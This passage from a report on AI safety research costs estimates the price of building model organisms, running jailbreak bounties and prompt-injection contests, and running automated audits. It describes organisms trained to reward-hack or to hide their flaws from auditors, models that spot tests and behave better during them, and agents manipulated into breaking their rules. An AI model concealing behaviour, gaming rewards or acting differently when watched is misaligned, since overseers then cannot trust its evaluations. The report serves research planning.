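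AuditBench shows how costs are split in a larger project. For each of 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them ordinary conversations. They also generated 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which a model showed the behaviour. They trained one adapter on the transcripts and another on the documents. They then added a second adapter to each, trained in one of two ways to stop the model from confessing. This gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

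Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the documents. At its old list price of $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, a set of 40,000 documents would cost about $130, assuming 1,500 tokens of instructions per document. A set of transcripts would cost about $250 at Sonnet's prices of $3 and $15, assuming each transcript took 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens across all calls. Both types of data would cost $5,300 for 14 behaviours. Adding concealment data would bring the total to about $12,000 if each type cost as much as the transcripts. Training all the adapters would take roughly 165 H100-hours, or $500, assuming 1,000 tokens per transcript and concealment sets the same size as the transcript sets. The token counts are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 25 for training to cost as much as the data.

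| Organism | Training data | Base model | H100-hours | Derived training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, original | 6,000 examples | GPT-4o | unknown | $75 |
| Emergent misalignment (Kaczér and colleagues) | 5,400 examples | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.3 | $1 |
| Sycophancy (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) | 20 examples, 20 times | 70B model | 0.05 | $0.14 |
| Reward hacking (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) | 1,000 examples, 10 times | 70B model | 1.2 | $4 |
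| Backdoor, hypothetical | 12,000 examples | 70B model | 1.4 | $4 |
| Transcripts, before concealment (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 6,000 transcripts | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | $4 |
| Documents, before concealment (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 40,000 documents | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.7 | $14 |
| Reinforcement learning, hypothetical | 102 million tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | hosted | $1,000 |

### Renting GPUs or using a hosted service

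Hosted services run the GPUs and charge by the training token. The table prices the 3-million-token job on several of them.

| Option | Rate | Cost of 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One rented H100, 32B model, LoRA | $3.00 an hour | $1–$3 |
| Eight rented H100s for an hour, 32B model, full fine-tuning | $24 an hour | $24 |
| Together AI, Qwen3.8 27B | $1.05 per million tokens | $4 (minimum charge) |
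| Together AI, Llama 3.3 70B | $2.03 per million tokens | $6 |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA | $4.10 per million tokens | $12 |
| Thinking Machines, Kimi K3.1 Pro, LoRA | $32 per million tokens | $96 |

*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Thinking Machines' Tinker service costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. Huynh's employer sells cloud computing, but the estimate is about right. Tinker charges $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, while the same training on a rented H100 at 15% to 35% utilisation would cost $0.12 to $0.27. The markup hardly matters for a single organism, since an hour of a fellow's time spent setting up a rented machine costs $125.

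Hosted services are most useful for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so the computation for training on 3 million tokens takes about one H100-hour. But holding the weights at 16 bits takes 70 H100s, which together rent for $210 an hour. Customers of Tinker, a hosted service, share the machines that hold the model, and each can train an adapter on it for $96.

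The disadvantage is that the provider decides which models to offer and for how long. Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.3 70B in June 2026, so a group that wants to extend AuditBench on the same model has to use Together AI or rent GPUs. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027, and will shut down GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions eight days later. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the original GPT-4o experiment on emergent misalignment. Open weights remain available after a provider retires a model, and interpretability researchers need them anyway.

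Researchers also have to pay to run the finished organism. Together AI charges $5.49 an hour for each H100 dedicated to a customer's own model, and a 70-billion-parameter organism needs at least two. Leaving two on over a weekend costs about $530, which is more than the estimated cost of training all 56 AuditBench models.

### Why the project costs more than the run

Kaczér and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours on A100s and the slower A40s. In a worked example, they estimate that 100 fine-tuning runs take 80 GPU-hours, or 48 minutes each. At that rate, the project used enough GPU time for about 1,250 runs. It needed that much because they compared several defences, tuned each one, and repeated the tests on four datasets and two model sizes. If an A100 costs about a third as much per hour as an H100, the GPU time cost at most $950. Their budget still limited them to a small RL experiment.

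Other fine-tuning studies give a better idea of how much work goes unreported. They did not build model organisms, but they used the same kinds of training.

- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying unsafe prompts, gives a complete bill of $88.60 for 109 hours on RTX 4090s, a consumer GPU. The main training runs took 45 of those hours, so the bill was 2.4 times what they alone would have cost.
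- *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports runs of 2 to 6 hours and a total of about 2,500 H100-hours, including sweeps and unreported settings. At $3.00 an hour, a run cost $6 to $18 and the project $7,500.
- *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that preliminary and unreported runs used about as much compute as the main ones, which took 8 to 24 A100-hours per seed. Experiments added after peer review took another 4,200 GPU-hours.

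RL projects have the same problem, and their runs are more expensive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes training on two H100s, sometimes with a third for evaluation, which costs $6 to $9 an hour. Most of the project's compute beyond the reported runs went to relaunching training.

Repeating a run with several seeds shows whether the flaw appears reliably. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for 70 billion, because of compute constraints. The arithmetic for training five seeds of the 70-billion-parameter reward hacker would cost only $18, so the limit was probably the memory needed for the larger model or the cost of later experiments.

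A modest project might fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model 60 times, once for each combination of four datasets, three learning rates and five seeds. Training would cost up to $190, data $190, generating answers about $240 and judging them $400, or roughly $1,000 in total. If unreported work adds as much as it did in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the compute bill would be about $2,500, which is what half a week of a fellow's time costs.

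### Does a cheap organism resemble a real flaw?

A flaw in an otherwise normal commercial model would probably be a side effect of long training on mixed data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of a single behaviour may leave much clearer traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws developed more diffusely.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested 54 organisms, built from two models of about 1 billion parameters using seven training techniques. Integrating the flawed data into training more realistically, instead of fine-tuning a finished model, often made the flaw harder to find with interpretability methods. The paper concludes that current organisms may not be valid stand-ins for testing those methods.

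Fine-tuning may also have unwanted side effects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that no organism it tested performed close to its base model on every measure, although most did well on MMLU. The organisms tended to follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences. One AuditBench model based on Qwen 3 14B used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. Models trained on synthetic documents brought up the fictional AI system or company from those documents in 15% of 18,584 completions, often when it was irrelevant to the prompt.

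Sheshadri replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format, and had used the Llama models for its main results. The Qwen training probably explains the broken reasoning, but not the references to a fictional AI system. Another commenter thought the word "fried" went too far, since a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow instructions less precisely, but agreed that the flaws were too conspicuous for the models to be good tests of auditors. Checking a 14-billion-parameter model for this sort of damage with MMLU takes about 7 million tokens and costs well under a dollar in GPU time. Arcadia's results suggest that a test of instruction-following should be added.

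More realistic training costs more, though how much more depends on which stage of training introduces the flaw. The table lists costs derived for a 32-billion-parameter model at 50% utilisation, assuming hypothetical but plausible amounts of data.

| Where the flaw enters | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tune of a finished model | 3 million | 0.3 | $1 |
| Same, with ten ordinary examples for each flawed one | 33 million | 3.6 | $11 |
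| Full supervised post-training | 2 billion | 216 | $650 |
| Mid-training, between pretraining and post-training | 50 billion | 5,400 | $16,000 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 6 trillion | 650,000 | $1.9 million |

A model organism made in pretraining or mid-training also has to go through post-training, which may remove the flaw. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites evidence that training on documents about misaligned AI makes models behave worse, but notes that the earlier work hadn't tested whether the effect lasts through the post-training that frontier reasoning models receive.

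Realistic training is affordable on small models. Post-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens costs about $20, so 54 of these models would cost around $1,100, less than two 32-billion-parameter organisms made the same way. But small models may not be capable of the flaws that matter most, such as sustained deception over a long task.

Defenders of cheap organisms argue that the right kind of realism depends on the purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms should be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle, natural ones show how a flaw could arise in ordinary training, and constructed ones imitate a feared future model. A worst-case organism can behave oddly as long as it is at least as hard to deal with as the real thing. A commenter objected to relying on the hope that it will be,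 and argued that organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent.

The post counts AuditBench as a worst-case suite, but the findings of *The Model Organism Lottery* are a serious problem for that classification. If fine-tuning a finished model makes a flaw easier to find, the organism isn't a worst case for interpretability methods. Better concealment training is a cheap partial remedy. Across all the auditing tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, an automated auditor found the behaviour in 51% of runs on the easiest type of AuditBench model and 22% on the hardest. The hardest type was trained on transcripts instead of documents and had stronger concealment training. By the estimates above, its data cost about $120 more than the easiest type's, but its training cost about $10 less.

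*Narrow finetuning is different* suggests mixing the flawed examples into broader data and checking that the effect still appears, which is the $11 option in the table. It also argues that a real tendency to scheme might also be conspicuous and fragile, so organisms with those properties could still be useful. A cheap organism can also be a natural one. *Three types of model organism* classes emergent misalignment as natural because nobody trains the model to misbehave broadly, and a 32-billion-parameter example costs about $1 to train.

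## The cost of red-teaming

Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has found yet, so most of their budget goes on attempts that find nothing. Someone who builds a model organism, by contrast, already knows which flaw to test for. When people make the attempts, their time usually costs far more than the compute. With automated tools, tokens are the main cost, unless someone has to read the transcripts, in which case that person's time becomes the main cost.

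### Bounties and competitions

A bug bounty rewards outsiders for the failures they report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for one that Anthropic ran on classifiers built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report showed Claude answering all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

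Anthropic paid out $95,000, because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered. That comes to $20 an hour, or $13 to $29 across the confidence interval for hours worked. At the fellow's rate of $125 an hour, the same work would have cost $590,000. The bounty was cheap because Anthropic paid mainly for results, so the participants bore the risk of finding nothing. The estimate of hours relies partly on what participants reported, which may be too high.

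In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One of the teams passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

Competitions that test many models at once produce far more findings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with 13 models, in which an attack usually also had to escape the user's notice to succeed.

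| Programme | Participants | Attempts | Rewards | Per participant | Findings | Per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 | not stated | $95,000 | $519 | 9 partial | $10,600 |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | 300,000 | $55,000 | $162 | 4 winning teams | $13,750 |
| Agent competition, 2025 | 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 | $86 | 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Agent competition, 2026 paper | 464 | 271,588 | $40,000 | $86 | 8,648 | $4.63 |

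Each of the nine partial findings is a report that answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. In the agent competitions, a finding is one successful attack on one model in one scenario, which is much easier. Many of these findings also overlap. Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios, so each distinct weakness cost much more than $4.63 to find.

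### What the prize money leaves out

Prize money excludes the organisers' time. If Anthropic's staff spent ten minutes on each of the 800 applications and an hour on each of the 113 reports, the work took about 246 hours. At $300 an hour, roughly a frontier lab's cash cost for staff time, that would come to $74,000, nearly as much as the rewards. Some reports take much longer to check. One seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers.

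Designing the test can cost more than the prizes. Dziemian and colleagues built their 41 scenarios with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. If each scenario took one person two days, the design work would have cost $197,000 at $300 an hour, five times the prize money.

Participants rarely pay for compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later bounties Anthropic replaced API credits with free access to the protected model. The reward total therefore excludes compute, which is probably a modest expense. If an attempt in the 2025 agent competition used 5,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 500 output tokens at $15 per million, it cost 2.25 cents. All 1.8 million attempts would then have cost $40,500, about a quarter of the prize money.

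Labs also have specialists test their models and safeguards, often before release. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI for testing versions of the classifiers, but don't say how many hours this took. By the earlier estimate, a level 5 researcher at the UK institute costs about $6,000 a week, whether or not they find anything, so three of them working four weeks would cost $72,000. This is most of what Anthropic paid in its first bounty, for about a tenth of the hours of testing.

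### Automated audits

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A model called the auditor invents a situation from a short written scenario and talks to the target, the model under test. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other behaviours. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The cost of a set of audits is:

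**cost = audits × (auditor + target + judge) + flagged transcripts × cost of human review**

The first brackets contain the average token costs of the three models: the auditor, the judge and the target. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 717,000 tokens per run. A run appears to be one pass through eight scenarios. The auditor used 65% of the tokens, mostly by rereading its own history from the cache. The judge used about 139,000 and the target 111,000.

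That is about 90,000 tokens per scenario, too few for a long audit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a default set of more than 170 scenarios with up to 30 turns each, and warns of "a non-trivial API spend". The table estimates this spend, assuming that every scenario runs for all 30 turns, that each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and another 500 to the auditor's private reasoning, and that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12.

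| Role | New input | Cached input | Output | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 48,500 | 754,000 | 30,000 | $2.74 | $0.61 |
| Target | 30,500 | 449,500 | 15,000 | $1.50 | $0.33 |
| Judge | 36,000 | 0 | 4,000 | $0.56 | $0.12 |
| **One audit** | **115,000** | **1,203,500** | **49,000** | **$4.80** | **$1.06** |
| **170 audits** | | | | **$820** | **$180** |

Without caching, the set would cost about $2,700 with Astra and about $57 with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that AgentField priced at $0.22 and $0.88 per million tokens. The estimate leaves out Petri's ability to go back and try a different approach, which lengthens an audit and gives the judge more to read.

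Labs run larger audits. *Petri*, a secondhand reference page, reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview used 362 scenarios, two auditor models and three judges. If each auditor ran every scenario once, the tests would cost about $4,300 at Astra's prices.

Using a cheaper judge saves little money and can cause severe failures to be underrated. In the example, switching only the judge from Astra to Terra saves about $75 across 170 audits. Gautam and colleagues tested judges of different sizes with their own auditing tool, taking GPT-5's ratings as the standard. A judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless, compared with about 10% for judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises using the strongest available judge and says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits.

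A single pass is also unreliable. With Gautam and colleagues' tool, a safe model's score on one run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Running the 170 audits ten times with Astra would cost $8,200.

People still have to check the results. Each of the 170 transcripts in the example runs to about 31,000 tokens, or 23,000 words. If the judge flags a tenth of them and a fellow spends 20 minutes on each flagged transcript, the review takes under six hours and costs $710, nearly as much as the API calls. Reading all 170 in full at 250 words a minute would take 260 hours and cost about $33,000, or 40 times the API bill.

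### Paying for more realistic audits

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's audits harder to recognise. Their auditor drafts several versions of each action, revises them using the target model's feedback and keeps the most realistic one. For the cost of 30 turns with this method, an ordinary auditor could take about 235. If turns cost the same on average, the method multiplies the cost of an audit by about eight, and the $820 set would cost about $6,400.

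To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the target model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time with ordinary Petri and 26% with the new method. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%, so it could still easily spot even the expensive audits.

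When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent the extra money on longer audits instead, the worst branch of a 235-turn audit showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but was less realistic. Longer audits therefore suit a team that wants to find as many failures as possible, while realistic audits give better evidence when they find nothing.

For coding agents, putting the target inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, is a cheaper way to improve realism. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% without the extra drafts. GPT-5.5's figure rose much less, from 0.1% to 3%.

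### Why findings cost more as models improve

If every attempt costs the same and is equally likely to succeed, the average cost per finding is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Dziemian and colleagues' competition paid about 15 cents in prizes per attempt. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, so a finding cost about $1.70 for Gemini and $29 for Opus. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which supports treating the success rate as constant within a competition.

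Anthropic's later bounties show a similar pattern at much higher prices. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious finding if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. They report total hours only for the newest system, where 198,000 attempts took 1,736 hours, or 114 attempts an hour. The table uses that pace as an estimate for the older systems and prices the time at $125 an hour.

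| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious findings | Attempts per finding | Hours per finding | Cost of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 470 | $59,000 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 990 | $124,000 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 1,000 | $125,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 1,736 | $217,000 |

The only serious finding against the production version took one person 30 hours. Counting only those hours would put its cost at $3,750, less than a fiftieth of the full cost, because that leaves out the work of everyone who failed.

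The trend is uncertain. If the first and last systems were equally robust and the attempts were independent, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions after testing the first two systems. Its top reward has risen from $15,000 in an early bounty to $25,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later $35,000.

False alarms add to the cost of automated audits:

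**cost per confirmed finding = (cost per audit + share flagged × cost per review) ÷ success rate**

Suppose an audit costs $4.80, reviewing a flagged transcript costs $42, and the judge flags every real failure and 5% of harmless transcripts. If one audit in 100 reveals a real failure, each confirmed finding costs about $730. If only one in 10,000 does, each one costs about $69,000, and the reviewer has to read about 500 false alarms to find it.

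### The price of finding nothing

One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail, but a set of clean results only limits how often it is likely to fail. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

**upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n**

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is three times the number of trials it would take, on average, to see the first failure if the true rate were exactly one in 10,000. Even a model with half that failure rate, one in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

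The cost depends on what counts as a trial:

| Trial | Cost each | Cost of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One question to GPT-6 Astra, judged by GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.04 | $1,200 |
| One human attempt, at 114 an hour and $125 an hour | $1.10 | $33,000 |
| One 30-turn Petri audit with GPT-6 Astra | $4.80 | $144,000 |
| One of Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits | $38 | $1.1 million |
| One active participant in Anthropic's first bounty | $519 | $15.6 million |

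The first row assumes 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per question. This test is cheap, but the resulting limit applies only to questions like those in the test. It is a poor guide to what a determined person could find after days of looking for a weakness, so the last row counts people instead of attempts.

Repeating the same scenarios also adds less evidence than running the same number of trials on new ones. A team could reach 30,000 audits by running Petri's 170 scenarios about 176 times each. If the scenario alone determined whether the model failed, those audits would amount to 170 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.8% instead of 0.01%. Writing new scenarios takes staff time that the table doesn't include.

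No participant in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of trying, but this is weak evidence that nobody could. If each of the 183 active participants counts as one trial, the upper limit on the share of similar people who could find one is 1.6%. The public challenge had one winning team among 339 participants, which is well within that limit, although its rules and questions were different.

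The limit also depends on who takes part. No participant in the bounty on the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found one after substantial effort and with automated tools.

An unclaimed red-teaming prize costs the sponsor little, but it may be weak evidence that the system is secure. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest to make an AI payment agent send money against its rules, with $5,000 for beating the hardest level. Nobody won the prize in 853 recorded attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about one in 280.

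### Can automated tools replace people?

A cheap Petri audit is no replacement for a bounty, because bounties test whether outsiders can defeat a model's safeguards, while Petri mostly tests for bad behaviour by the model itself. Automated tools that attack safeguards directly are more comparable to bounties.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges hosted by the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attempts, and because they chose to do so, they may have been more skilled than the others. The 22-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much automation would help an average tester.

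Success rates can also be hard to compare because the tasks differ. In the human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), participants had to make an agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's legitimate one, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's task. The paper's main results therefore judge human attacks by the easier standard too. The contest paid $14,600 to the top seven participants, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

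People and automated tools also find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural inputs that automated methods find with access to a model's internals. People have also discovered some strategies that work on many models but that automated methods don't find. Cunningham and colleagues still recommend regular human testing because developers can overfit their defences to a fixed set of automated tests.

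Competitions can supply those automated tests. The organisers of the 2025 agent competition selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark, which cost about $37 each in prize money. At 2 cents per attempt, running all of them against a new model would cost about $110, excluding judging. Most of the agents they tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. However, defences and attacks both change quickly, and Dziemian and colleagues aim to hold new competitions and update their own benchmark every quarter. At $40,000 per competition, the prizes would cost $160,000 a year.

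## Compute set against pay, by method and by organisation

A week of a fellow's time costs about $5,000, a nonprofit researcher's about $12,000 and a frontier-lab researcher's about $30,000. Dividing the compute costs of the four methods by these rates gives the weeks of staff time that the same money would buy.

| Compute | Type | Cost | Fellow-weeks | Nonprofit weeks | Frontier-lab weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
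| One SAE, 1.5 billion tokens | Run | $36 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | Run | $11,500 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Project | $3,600 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma Scope, without storage | Project | $106,000 | 21 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| MLE-Bench, one pass with o1-preview | Run | $5,500 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Project | $40,000 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
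| One 32B model organism, training only | Run | $1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Sixty fine-tuning runs, with data and testing | Project | $2,500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AuditBench, 56 models, data and training | Project | $12,500 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 170 Petri audits with GPT-6 Astra | Run | $820 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The same audits, ten times | Project | $8,200 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

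Most of the project costs are minimums, because they leave out some or all of the failed and exploratory runs.

A project spent more on compute than on people only if it took fewer person-weeks than the last three columns list. Even the money spent on Gemma Scope's compute would pay one frontier-lab researcher for only three and a half weeks.

### One project for each method

The compute-to-labour ratio also depends on how many people work on a project and for how long. The following projects are hypothetical, but their unit costs come from the method sections.

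For the sparse autoencoder project, two researchers spend 16 weeks studying a small model. They train 45 SAEs at $36 each, covering three layers at five sparsity levels with three random seeds. Evaluation costs as much as training. Failed and unreported runs multiply the GPU bill by 2.4, the figure from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. Writing and checking labels for 100,000 features adds $2,350, for a total of about $10,100.

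For the agentic evaluation, three researchers spend 12 weeks testing six models on 500 existing software tasks, with eight attempts per task. The 24,000 attempts cost $53,000 at $2.22 each. Pilots and discarded runs add 50%, bringing the total to $80,000. If the team instead ran MLE-Bench eight times per model, at o1-preview's cost of $5,500 a run, the total would be $396,000, including the same 50% for pilots and discarded runs.

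The model organism project takes two researchers 12 weeks. They carry out the $2,500 set of 60 fine-tuning runs and pay for two reinforcement learning runs on a hosted service at $1,000 each. They also rent an H100 for 40 hours a week to study the finished models, which costs $1,440 over the project. These costs total about $5,900.

In the red-teaming project, two researchers spend ten weeks auditing three models with Petri. Running the 170 scenarios ten times on each model costs $24,600 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and pilots again add half, for a total of $36,900. If the judge flags a tenth of the 5,100 transcripts and each flagged transcript takes 20 minutes to review, the team spends 170 of its 800 hours on review.

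| Project | Person-weeks | Compute | Ratio, fellows | Ratio, nonprofit | Ratio, frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 32 | $10,100 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agentic evaluation, software tasks | 36 | $80,000 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Agentic evaluation, MLE-Bench | 36 | $396,000 | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Model organisms | 24 | $5,900 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Automated red-teaming | 20 | $36,900 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

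Only MLE-Bench costs about as much in compute as in researcher pay, because each rollout lasts up to a day and includes GPU time for the agent's own experiments. The frontier-lab column includes equity in pay. Without equity, a lab's ratios would be close to the nonprofit's.

When people do the red-teaming, compute is a small part of the cost. Participants spent 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first invited bounty, which would have used about $12,000 of compute at 114 attempts an hour and 2.25 cents an attempt. Rewards and estimated staff time came to $169,000, so the ratio of compute to pay was about 0.07.

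### Which results survive a doubling

The estimates of pay, GPU prices and the number of runs could each easily be off by a factor of two. The table shows the effect of doubling each one separately, using the nonprofit rate.

| Project | Base ratio | Pay doubles | GPU price doubles | Runs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agentic evaluation, software tasks | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
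| Agentic evaluation, MLE-Bench | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Model organisms | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Automated red-teaming | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

In the GPU column, API prices stay the same. If they doubled too, the effect would match the last column. In the last column, staff time also stays fixed, although twice as many runs would probably take longer to analyse.

SAE and model organism projects spend far more on people than on compute under any of these changes. Even with fellows' pay, twice the GPU price and twice the runs combined, their ratios reach only 0.22 and 0.17. Agentic evaluations and automated audits also remain more compute-heavy than SAE and organism projects if any single figure doubles. The main exception would be an SAE project on the scale of Gemma Scope, where $106,000 of compute over the same 32 person-weeks would give a ratio of 0.28 at the nonprofit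 rate, excluding storage.

It is much less certain whether a long-task evaluation costs more in compute or in researcher pay. The MLE-Bench ratio can be above or below 1 depending on the assumptions used, and it relies on token prices from 2024.

### What fellowships allow for compute

Fellowships publish both a stipend and a compute allowance, so their terms show what funders expect a researcher to need. Anthropic offered its first fellows, who started in March 2025, $2,100 a week and a shared budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute, human data and other research costs. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and MATS publish comparable terms. Astra pairs fellows with senior researchers in Berkeley for about six months. MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London, sets new terms for each cohort.

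The table converts everything to months. The full cost adds the earlier allowances for payroll tax, insurance, a desk and meals to each stipend.

| Programme and cohort | Stipend | Compute allowance | Compute ÷ stipend | Compute ÷ full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $9,100 | $10,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | $16,700 | $15,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Constellation, September 2026 | $8,400 | up to $15,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
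| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,400 | $4,300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The ratio of compute to stipend overstates the ratio of compute to labour, because supporting a fellow costs more than the stipend. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of one more fellow in summer 2025 at $35,000, when the stipend was $12,000 for ten weeks. MATS also pays for housing, which the table leaves out. Counting housing at an assumed $2,500 a month would lower the winter 2027 ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. Counting mentors' time would lower all the ratios further. For example, two hours a week from a frontier-lab researcher would lower Anthropic's 2026 ratio from 0.7 to about 0.5.

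Even so, the allowances are far larger than most of the hypothetical projects would cost. Two fellows with $15,000 a month each could spend $111,000 over 16 weeks, eleven times the cost of the SAE project. The software evaluation would use about two-thirds of its team's allowance, and only the MLE-Bench version would cost more than the allowance.

The gap is partly because an allowance is usually a ceiling. A programme has to set it before fellows choose their projects, and a limit that suited model organisms would rule out many evaluations. For winter 2027, MATS distinguishes broadly between types of work, with up to $8,000 a month for non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 for technical ones. The hypothetical projects also leave out AI research tools, such as coding agents. A fellow who runs several of these all day could spend a lot on tokens without running any experiments.

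Anthropic's first cohort of fellows had an allowance of $10,000 a month for six months, and its 2026 fellows have $15,000 a month for four, so both come to $60,000 per placement. The monthly allowance is also $15,000 for the cohort starting in January 2027. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. If they all had a similar allowance and used all of it, they spent about $12 million in total. None of the programmes publishes average spending, which would be much better evidence.

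OpenAI also gives its safety fellows a monthly stipend, compute support and API credits. Its announcement describes these in general terms, so it doesn't help to estimate the ratio of compute to pay.

### Grants for compute

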